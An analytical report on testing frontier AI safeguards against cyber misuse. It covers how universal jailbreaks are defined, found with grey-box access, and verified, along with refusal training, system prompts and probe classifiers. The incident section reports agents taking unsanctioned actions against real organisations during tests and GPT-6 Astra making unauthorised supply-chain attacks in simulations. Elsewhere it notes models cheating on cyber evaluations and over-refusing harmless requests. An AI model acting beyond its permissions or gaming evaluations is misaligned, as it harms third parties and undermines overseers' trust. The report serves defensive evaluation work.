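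The 5% comes from an automated attacker on short tasks, so it is weak evidence of what skilled people could do with more time. AISI's testers spent about two more days on Fable 5 after their first success. They got the model to take several malicious steps in some agentic tasks, but by the launch they could not reliably get it to complete long ones. AISI described these results as interim and warned against comparing the time they took with the times from its tests of other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. The difference between the days spent on Fable 5 and the six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't show that one product is several times safer.

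Mythos 5's scores show what capabilities would be exposed if Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, but actual failures may be only partial. Anthropic later reviewed the reported bypass that led to Fable 5's temporary suspension and concluded that it had exposed nothing unique to a Mythos-level model. A jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that an attacker can use the model's full capabilities, and testers have to check what the jailbroken product can still do.

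### When one test might be enough

The exception is a model that cannot do anything dangerous. Its safeguards hardly matter, so a good capability evaluation is sufficient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this argument an "inability safety case" and contrasts it with a case based on mitigations, which a developer needs once its model has dangerous capabilities. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), developers at that time relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they said so.

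For the leading models, that exception no longer covers cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and GPT-6 Astra Critical. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, but still thought its performance strong enough to require new safeguards before a public release. A developer that wants to rely on a model's inability also needs a wide margin, because a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

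In theory, perfect safeguards would also be an exception, because they would make the ceiling irrelevant to public misuse. No developer has shown that it has them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

Another way to reduce testing would be to predict one result from the other. More capable models might be better at recognizing attempts to manipulate them, and if that effect were strong, a capability score would roughly predict their resistance. Some evidence supports this idea. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5 was good at judging a conversation as a whole. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones had already put together.

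However, the effect seems to be weak. AISI and the testing company Gray Swan ran a competition in which people attacked many models, and Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant. Davies attributed the much larger improvements his team had seen to targeted investment by developers, for example in separate classifiers.

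His most persuasive comparison involves a single model. AISI's team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for the biological misuse that the developer had concentrated on blocking, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general intelligence can't explain this thirtyfold difference in time, because it was the same in both cases.

Those figures are older than the 2026 models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models in July 2026 varied more than a hundredfold. More capable models would presumably also make better attackers. Anthropic built its automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 with its refusals removed.

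A safety case needs both results, and a single test of the finished product can't supply them, even if it measures the risk directly. A low score on that test could mean that the model is weak or that the safeguards are strong. The developer needs to know which, because strong safeguards can fail suddenly.

Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure. In their example, a universal jailbreak appears after release, and the product then behaves as if it had no safeguards. The risk takes three months to rise above the level the developer considers acceptable, because amateurs need time to carry out their plans. The developer has promised to fix problems or restrict access within one month, so it has time to respond. With a more capable model, the rise could take less than one month, and the promised response would be too slow. A developer that had tested only the finished product could not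 run this simulation, because it would not know what the model could do without safeguards.

Developers have no accepted way to use the results of the two tests together. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed method for judging whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. The question of how much stronger would be harder to state if the two tests were combined into a single measurement.

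### Open-weight models

The argument applies least well to open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards. The system they use is then nearly the same as the one tested in the capability evaluation. What they can get from it depends mostly on the model's maximum capability and their own skill at eliciting it.

A safeguard test of an open-weight model can still be informative, as FAR.AI showed with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent it harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three jailbreaks, and each succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every domain. They estimated that the quickest would take an attacker 15 minutes and the slowest 150 minutes. The quickest was a public jailbreak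 for an earlier DeepSeek model, which they reused unchanged.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding when tested. Testing this matters because a jailbreak can make a model comply but answer badly. This test is in effect a small capability evaluation inside a safeguard evaluation.

FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's official API and did not modify the weights. The results therefore describe the hosted product, which DeepSeek could protect by adding classifiers. The attacks took little effort on the API, and they would presumably take no more on a downloaded copy, since the same prompts should work for anyone with a computer able to run the model.

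For open-weight models, then, how capable they are matters more. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put its overall capabilities about eight months behind the leading models. The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity. AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

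If the gap stays at that level, safeguards on a closed model keep a given hacking ability out of general circulation for roughly half a year, until an open model offers something similar without safeguards. That delay is still useful because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws, but even an excellent safeguard result is evidence of only temporary protection.

Safeguards within the weights could extend this period. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but it did not necessarily survive further training by a user. A useful safeguard evaluation for an open-weight model would measure how much data, computing power and skill a person needs to restore the missing ability.

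### Incidents during capability tests

A capability evaluation can itself be dangerous. Around the end of July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took what AISI's *Incident Report* calls unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* gives the figures. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, including the cyber safety classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the actions caused real-world harm. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that neither model was commercially available in the configuration that AISI had tested.

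The safeguards that might have stopped the incident were off, and no one was trying to get past them, so the incident doesn't prove that Fable 5's safeguards failed or that an ordinary customer could have got the same behaviour from ChatGPT. It is better evidence about the risks of running such tests with an open internet connection. AISI has since changed the security of its testing environment.

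The incident is still relevant to some people outside AISI, despite the configuration. Anthropic's vetted partners use Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, which is fairly close to what AISI tested, and they may give it access to real networks. The public product has the same weights, so it could share any tendency to act without permission, even if the classifiers catch most of the effects in cyber work.

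Such a tendency can also vary between models in ways that scores on the two tests would not reveal. In simulations AISI ran in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked for the attack in AISI's incident, so finding such behaviour before release requires testing what a model does on its own initiative.

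## Universal jailbreaks: what counts as one, and how one is found and verified

Serious hacking with an AI model takes many steps. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 assumes that attackers need dozens to hundreds of exchanges before the model adds much to what they could already do. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about narrow ones. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every exchange has to spend effort finding each one, and the model's work gets worse along the way.

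OpenAI also says that the effort required for separate jailbreaks rises exponentially, but that depends on whether an attacker has to start over after being blocked. Suppose a task has ten steps and the safeguards stop half of all attempts at each one. An attacker who has to start over after every block will need about 1,000 runs on average, since 2^10 is 1,024, while one who can continue from the last successful step will need only about 20 attempts. The effort grows exponentially with the number of steps in the first case and proportionally in the second. A jailbreak that works at every step removes most of that effort in both cases.

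### Three definitions

OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak by how many different prohibited requests it works on without being redesigned. It asks outside testers to show prohibited output on "multiple examples", which leaves room for judgement because five similar requests are much easier to cover than fifty varied ones.

Davies, of AISI, puts more weight on what the attacker can accomplish, describing universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model. He compares them to a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information, and contrasts them with getting a model to write something toxic once.

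Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks has a score for breadth, meaning how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero. The scale has separate scores for uplift, for the effort of turning the jailbreak into a working attack, and for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

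The same attack can meet one of these definitions and not another. For example, AISI's first jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 worked on single messages, but by the launch its testers still could not reliably complete long agentic tasks. The attack would meet OpenAI's definition if it covered enough different requests, but it would not meet Davies's, because the user could not depend on it to finish a long process. On Anthropic's scale, it might score well for breadth and less well for uplift.

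An attack that completes a single break-in but works against only one flaw is closer to what Davies describes than a list of answers would be. However, OpenAI would call it narrow, and Anthropic would give it no points for breadth.

For cyber misuse, Davies's definition comes closest to describing what an attacker needs. OpenAI's definition is easier to test, which is probably why developers use it for a first check.

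### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a jailbreak universal may mean that it works across many requests, lasts through a long task, works on several models, or leaves the model as capable as before. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others.

Testers check whether a jailbreak works across different prohibited requests by trying it on a list of them. The result depends on what the list covers. If every request is about one kind of software flaw, a jailbreak that gets an answer to all of them may still fail on a request about another kind.

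A jailbreak is much harder to sustain through a long task than to use on a list of separate requests. Suppose it gets past the safeguards on 99% of the model's steps, each step is independent, and a single block ends the run. It would then survive a 200-step task only about 13% of the time, because 0.99^200 is about 0.13. At 99.9% per step, it would survive about 82% of the time. A jailbreak that looks nearly perfect on single requests can therefore fail most long tasks. In a real task, the steps are not independent. An attack that has passed fifty similar steps may well pass the next fifty, while safeguards that examine the whole conversation have more evidence as it grows. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked across many requests and, as Digital Watch reported, also in agentic settings with many turns.

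None of the three definitions requires a jailbreak to work on more than one model, though some jailbreaks do. FAR.AI's quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model. But success on one product is weak evidence that an attack will work on another, even within the same model family. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal activity, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, does not. That difference alone could make an attack that works on Luna fail on Sol.

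The remaining property, which testers most easily overlook, is the quality of the model's work. A jailbroken model may comply and then do the work badly, which is of little use to an attacker who can't tell good output from bad. Anthropic's scale gives a technique a lower uplift score if it produces many outputs and only some of them work, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

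### Who searches, and with what

Expert testers find many of the jailbreaks that developers publish. By the time of his talk, Davies's team had been working with most of the leading developers for two years, and its daily work was looking for new attacks. OpenAI's private testing organisations combine people with automated tools. Many of these organisations return for successive launches, which saves time because they already know OpenAI's policies and can build on their earlier attacks. But they may also keep looking in the same places, which is a reason to bring in newcomers as well.

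Bounty programmes pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had participants attack a weaker model behind very similar safeguards. After the launch, it opened a programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 itself on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Someone who attacks the public product sees only what a customer sees, so a jailbreak found this way is good evidence of what outsiders can do. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong, the reward may be too small to attract the best people, or somebody may have found a jailbreak and kept it secret.

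In an automated search, software generates candidate attacks, tries them and refines the ones that come closest to working. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on such searches for GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100, a GPU chip used to run AI models, for about 80 years. OpenAI can repeat a search after every change to the safeguards, and it planned to keep searching continuously after the launch. But the search maximises whatever score the developer gives it, so if the scoring program counts confident nonsense as a working exploit, the search will find attacks that produce such nonsense.

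No method replaces the others, and better defenses do not necessarily stop new attacks. Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders had improved, and he expected determined attackers to keep doing so.

### What grey-box access adds

When a request fails, an ordinary user sees a refusal or an interrupted answer and usually can't tell which safeguard was responsible. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.6 could tell because they had grey-box access, meaning they could see some of the system's internals. They used a special version of the API that behaved like the product but showed them the classifiers' verdicts in real time. They could also read the reasoning of the model that reviews flagged conversations, and AISI had the exact wording of the policy.

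A made-up example shows roughly how much it helps to see each safeguard's verdict separately. Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards, and for each safeguard one of ten possible variations works. A tester who sees each verdict can work on one safeguard at a time and needs at most 30 attempts. An outsider who learns only that the whole attempt failed may need as many as 1,000. Real safeguards overlap, and outsiders pick up some hints, so the actual advantage could be much smaller. It is still large enough that hours of grey-box testing are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

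A jailbreak found with grey-box access shows that the product has a weakness, though not necessarily one an outsider could have discovered. But using a jailbreak generally takes less access than finding it, so if a tester's notes leaked, a person with an ordinary account could presumably use the attack on the same version of the product.

Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is more informative if they had grey-box access. If skilled testers can see every verdict and still find nothing, outsiders with the same skill and time would probably find nothing either. But outsiders are more numerous and have no launch date to meet, so they may put in more effort than the testers did and find a jailbreak the testers missed.

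### From a candidate to a verified jailbreak

OpenAI's process for GPT-5.6 begins with a quick check on several prohibited requests. Graders score the model's answers against a rubric, a written guide to what counts as prohibited output. They may miss a harmful answer because it opens with a refusal, or flag a useless one because it looks dangerous. The check can also mislead if the policy actually allows the requests.

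Anthropic gives an example of that last problem in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies it hired to attack the product, reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Reviewers read the transcripts and found that all 11 consisted of help the policy allows. In one, the model had identified and patched a flaw. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit, and the remaining four produced one only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

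Anthropic concluded that none of the 11 was a break of its safeguards and that less capable models could probably do the same unaided. This seems reasonable, though a sceptic could object that four sessions did end in an exploit, regardless of what the policy permits, and that Anthropic was judging its own product. Both the conclusion and the objection depend on the transcripts, which a count of "breaks" leaves out.

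An attack that passes the quick check goes on to a long agentic benchmark. OpenAI used CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing on which Astra later scored 100%. A high score is better evidence than a list of answers, because the attack has to keep working while the model runs tools and reacts to the results. If the benchmark is too easy, though, a jailbreak could damage the model's ability without lowering the score much. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Fable 5.1 card because its models had come too close to the top score.

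Testers also need to know which model completed a task. Fable passes most flagged requests to a weaker model, so a completed task does not by itself prove that the attacker reached the stronger one. AISI found that models sometimes cheat on cyber evaluations, and when they do, a success may have nothing to do with the jailbreak.

The developer then tries to reproduce the attack. A language model's output is partly random, so a real jailbreak may not work every time. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts, a developer who tries it five times has about a 17% chance of seeing only failures. The product may also have changed since the tester used it. A failed reproduction is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a report unless the developer has tried many times on the version the tester used. OpenAI asks its testers to submit full records of their attacks, which makes the attacks easier to reproduce.

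Once the developer has reproduced the attack, it can change the safeguards. A fix that is too narrow misses slightly different forms of the attack. Developers also need to measure false positives, because an overly broad fix blocks legitimate security work.

The last stage is to retest the version the public will get, ideally with variations of the attack as well as the original. AISI could not do this for GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem. Later releases need retesting too. OpenAI runs regression tests, which repeat old attacks on a new product to check that earlier fixes still work.

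People usually post jailbreak claims on social media before anyone has verified them. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### GPT-5.6: four scores for one attack

OpenAI published unusually clear figures for the best universal jailbreak that its automated search found against GPT-5.6 Sol. All four come from CyberGym.

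| Condition | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% | The model's normal ability on these tasks |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% | How much ability remains when the model is jailbroken |
| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, before the fixes | 10.0% | How much an attacker could get from the product |
| The same jailbreak, after the fixes | 0% | Whether the fixes stop this attack |

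The first two scores differ by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, so the jailbreak barely affected the model's performance on this benchmark. If OpenAI had tested only with blocking switched off, the attack would have looked like a complete success. A low score from the finished product alone wouldn't have shown whether the safeguards had worked or the jailbreak had made the model less capable.

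The jailbroken model completed 83.0% of tasks without the safeguards and 10.0% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 88% of the tasks the attacker could otherwise have completed. This comparison separates the model's capability from the effect of its safeguards. Each success with the safeguards on was a whole task, sometimes involving hundreds of tool calls, and not just an answer to a question.

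Whether 10% is low depends on the attacker. Someone who needs to break into one particular company will usually fail on the first attempt, but someone who attacks thousands of poorly defended systems, and doesn't care which ones they get into, can do a lot of damage at that rate. OpenAI's threat model includes the second kind of attacker, so OpenAI had good reason to make further changes before the launch.

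Those changes reduced the score to 0%. The result is strong for this attack, but it does not prove that the attack can never succeed. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, an attack with a true success rate of 3% would still score zero about 5% of the time. More importantly, OpenAI had studied this attack and strengthened the safeguards against it, so a different attack might exploit a weakness that the fixes did not address.

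AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to each set of findings. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. Some of them let the model complete long agentic tasks, including finding software flaws and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks appeared not to affect the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

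Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the particular jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The four private organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI states that it mitigated everything they found before release. OpenAI's statement is compatible with AISI's expectation, because a developer can fix every known jailbreak and still have good reason to expect more.

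AISI's results better indicate what would have happened in another round, since AISI had found a new jailbreak after each earlier round of fixes. They are a poor basis for estimating how long an outsider would take, because AISI had extensive grey-box access. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the aim is to make them take considerable time and effort to discover.

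More than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search by OpenAI did not find every possible attack, and a small group of experts could still find new ones within hours. The search may well have helped OpenAI remove many jailbreaks that AISI would otherwise have found first, but the number of hours spent searching doesn't measure how many weaknesses are left.

### Does a jailbroken model get worse?

The loss of 0.6 points was for one attack on one model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5, the least capable, to Opus 4.6. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, took the jailbreaks from bounty submissions, expert red-teamers and academic papers.

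They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions as a harmless substitute for tests of dangerous knowledge. Most were about biology, because many of the jailbreaks had been developed against safeguards on biological weapons. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as an attacker would. They then compared that score with the model's score without a jailbreak.

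Earlier research had found that complex jailbreaks made models perform considerably worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues found that the tax was much smaller for more capable models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

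The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the question set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended least. The researchers treated this pattern as suggestive because there were only five sets, which also differed in subject and format.

An average over 28 jailbreaks probably overstates the capability loss a determined attacker would face, because the attacker can choose a jailbreak that barely reduces capability. At least one jailbreak in the study got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% or more of 25 harmful biology prompts, on each of three protected models, while reducing the models' scores by less than 5%. The researchers recommend that safety cases not assume that jailbreaks make a leading model meaningfully less capable.

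In one preliminary test, however, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance on an agentic task by 40% on average, a result that bears directly on hacking. The researchers used a version of the model without refusals, so the loss came from the jailbreaks interfering with the work rather than from refusals. Small errors have more chances to accumulate in long tasks, so a larger loss is plausible.

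That figure is an average over several attacks, while OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's loss of 0.6 points for only the best attack it had found, so the two results are consistent. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The recommendation therefore looks sound for cyber misuse too, although science questions alone could not have shown this. Many jailbreaks may ruin a long task, but a developer that relied on this would be assuming that attackers won't find one that doesn't.

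### Results for later models

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier test periods and systematic variations of known attacks. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or the variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. New searches found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place and was still testing them against new attacks when it published the system card.

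Running Astra itself during this search took about 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure leaves out the computing power used by the models that generated the attacks. OpenAI's attacking software had also become more efficient, partly because of GPT-Red, a model it trained specifically to attack other models. The figure therefore does not mean that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards and received feedback on which stage had blocked each attempt. An attack counted only if it produced behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block and the model could still do the work. Testers screened attacks on a small part of ExploitBench and used the full benchmark to measure any loss of ability. None of the organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

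This result is encouraging, particularly given the access the testers had. But it is not directly comparable with AISI's results for GPT-5.6, because different people did the testing and the criteria were stricter than the quick check OpenAI used as a first screen for GPT-5.6. A jailbreak that worked on many single questions but failed on exploits could have been left out of the headline result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer runs, which matters more for hacking than robustness on single answers.

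SecureBio ran a different kind of test, sending Astra's protected version a mixture of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99%. The safeguards had become stricter on both kinds of request. The test measures how well they cover ordinary requests, but provides little evidence of how they would hold up against someone looking for a universal jailbreak.

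OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September with the safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The new models are better at refusing. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, with the production classifiers off, GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 59%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. The jailbreaks AISI found against GPT-5.6 are still relevant to the new models because the safeguards share a design, though improved refusals and later patches may have blocked some of them.

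For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published results from three outside companies:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the attack and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, and it did not obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automatically, and could not get any output that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
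- Gray Swan used an automated attacker. In 24 scenarios with known software flaws it got no working exploit, and in conversations covering 200 harmful or dual-use questions it got useful information on two, both dual-use.

Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 to Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could make up to 400 calls to the product and was told when it had been blocked. The agreement between four different attackers is better evidence than any one result, but it covers only the attacks they tried. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the classifiers as extremely difficult but not impossible.

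Neither developer's account of jailbreak testing for Astra and Fable 5.1 lists AISI among the outside testers, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round. The published results therefore don't show how much of the apparent improvement comes from stronger safeguards and how much from the absence of the most successful known attacker. OpenAI was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make results easier to compare, but a sound comparison would also require the same testers to attack both products.

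The Fable 5.1 results may not hold for its successor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model in November, again in one version with strong cyber safeguards and another for vetted organisations. Some of the classifiers need retraining for each new model, so testers have to repeat both the attacks that worked before and the ones that failed.

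## Safeguards inside the conversation: refusals, system prompts and classifiers

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can train the model to refuse more reliably, rewrite the system prompt, or retrain the classifiers that check the conversation. Rewriting the prompt takes minutes, while the other changes need new training and new tests. These safeguards also fail in different ways, so attackers have less to overcome when a developer relies on only one.

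### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer shows the model requests it should decline and requests it should answer, and adjusts the weights until the responses match the policy. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also trained its models on simulated cyber tasks that involve tools, so that they learn to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

The main model has more information than most of the other safeguards, because it processes the whole conversation, the system prompt and its own reasoning. It can also refuse only part of a request, for example by explaining how a flaw works but not writing the exploit, whereas a classifier would usually block the whole answer or none of it. Its weakness is that the same network does the work and determines whether to do it, and the attacker's text is part of the input to that decision. Wording that makes an attack look legitimate can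 therefore change the decision without reducing the model's ability to help with the attack.

Test scores show how much refusals depend on wording. In OpenAI's test of refusal training, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 on cyber conversations from real use, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. With the classifiers off, Sol refused only 59% of the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks. The two sets also differ in other ways, but the jailbreaks were hard mainly because they were designed to get past refusals.

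GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the same jailbreaks. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 54% to 64% for Sol and 88% to 94% for Astra, are far apart, so chance can't explain the improvement. Part of it may come from the prompts, which OpenAI had attacker models write to beat earlier GPT models. A prompt tuned to one model's weaknesses may work less well on another. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so Astra probably hadn't just learned to recognise particular attacks, but that attacker was also targeting older models.

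A second test avoids this problem because its attackers adapt to each model's answers. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's attempts. If it had an independent 91.5% chance of resisting each of ten attempts, it would pass about 41% of the time (0.915^10 ≈ 0.41). With a 59% chance, it would pass about 0.5% of the time. Astra's improvement therefore matters more against a persistent attacker than the two percentages suggest, but on this arithmetic such an attacker would still succeed more often than not.

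Cyber was also Astra's worst category. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreaks about violence and biology. Sol had refused only 5.8% of the jailbreaks in the high-risk biology set, so its protection against such attacks came almost entirely from its classifiers.

A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing too much. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 99.8% of the severe requests safely, compared with 94.3% for Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless ones, compared with Sol's 1.1%. Handling severe requests more safely does not always mean refusing more harmless ones. Astra did better on both measures than GPT-5.4, which wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests.

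### The system prompt

The system prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI gives this as a reason for putting GPT-5.6's rules on confirming risky computer actions in the system prompt. OpenAI can update the rules quickly if a problem appears, and a business that builds on the model can set its own. A bank, for example, could require the model to ask before every payment.

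A system prompt adds text to the model's input but cannot inspect or block the model's answer. The model's training determines how much weight it gives that text relative to the user's messages. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's messages. This training now works very well on tests designed to measure it. When OpenAI had an attacker model pose as a user and try to override higher-priority instructions, Astra followed those instructions 99.99% of the time.

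The two tests measure different things, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 91.5%, even though it looks far better. In the first, the attacker needs the model to disobey a rule, which a cyber attacker may not need. If the system prompt allows help with authorised security work only, a user who falsely claims to have authorisation isn't asking the model to break the rule, and the model has no independent way to check the claim.

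The system prompt also adds little protection if refusal training has already failed, because both depend on the same model's interpretation of the request. A jailbreak that misleads the model about what it is doing will probably defeat both. An attacker with an API account can also write the developer's part of the instructions, which takes priority over the user's. A system prompt is therefore useful for rules that honest users want followed, and as a stopgap while the developer trains a stronger safeguard.

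### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier that screens the prompt can block a request before the main model generates anything, but its decision can draw only on the request. A classifier that screens the answer checks the text the user would receive. Because chat products display text as the model generates it, this classifier has to run during generation, and the user may have read part of an answer before it is flagged.

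The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution is a written set of rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic training examples and trains the classifiers on them. To change what the classifiers block, Anthropic rewrites the rules and repeats the process.

The 2025 version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, or about one query in 260. Both made it hard to use widely. Further testing also found attacks that exploited this separation by arranging harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself.

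These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks was a bad sign for Anthropic because it suggested that someone could find a similar attack that weakened the model less.

### The January 2026 version

The first fix in the new version, which Anthropic's researchers described in January 2026, was an exchange classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It can therefore recognise harmful content that looks innocent alone, but it takes 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers.

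To reduce compute, the researchers used two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more compute. The first stage can have a fairly high rate of false positives because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activity. For every token, the main model computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each of them by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

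p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from every layer of the model at token t. W is the list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The probe needs little computation because the main model has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

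Two adjustments in training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. The second was needed because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to give those harmless openings high scores. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which let it score the opening as harmless and raise the score only when the content became harmful.

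In the finished system, the probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination works better than either part because the two make fairly different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% if they always miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for the same reason.

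The table compares the stages of the work. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
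| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and less than a twentieth as much as the older design.

The final system refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a trial on real traffic in December 2025. The reported rate for the 2025 version was 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it, so the improvement is smaller than the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%. Two of the intermediate versions also refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of false refusals is somewhat lower.

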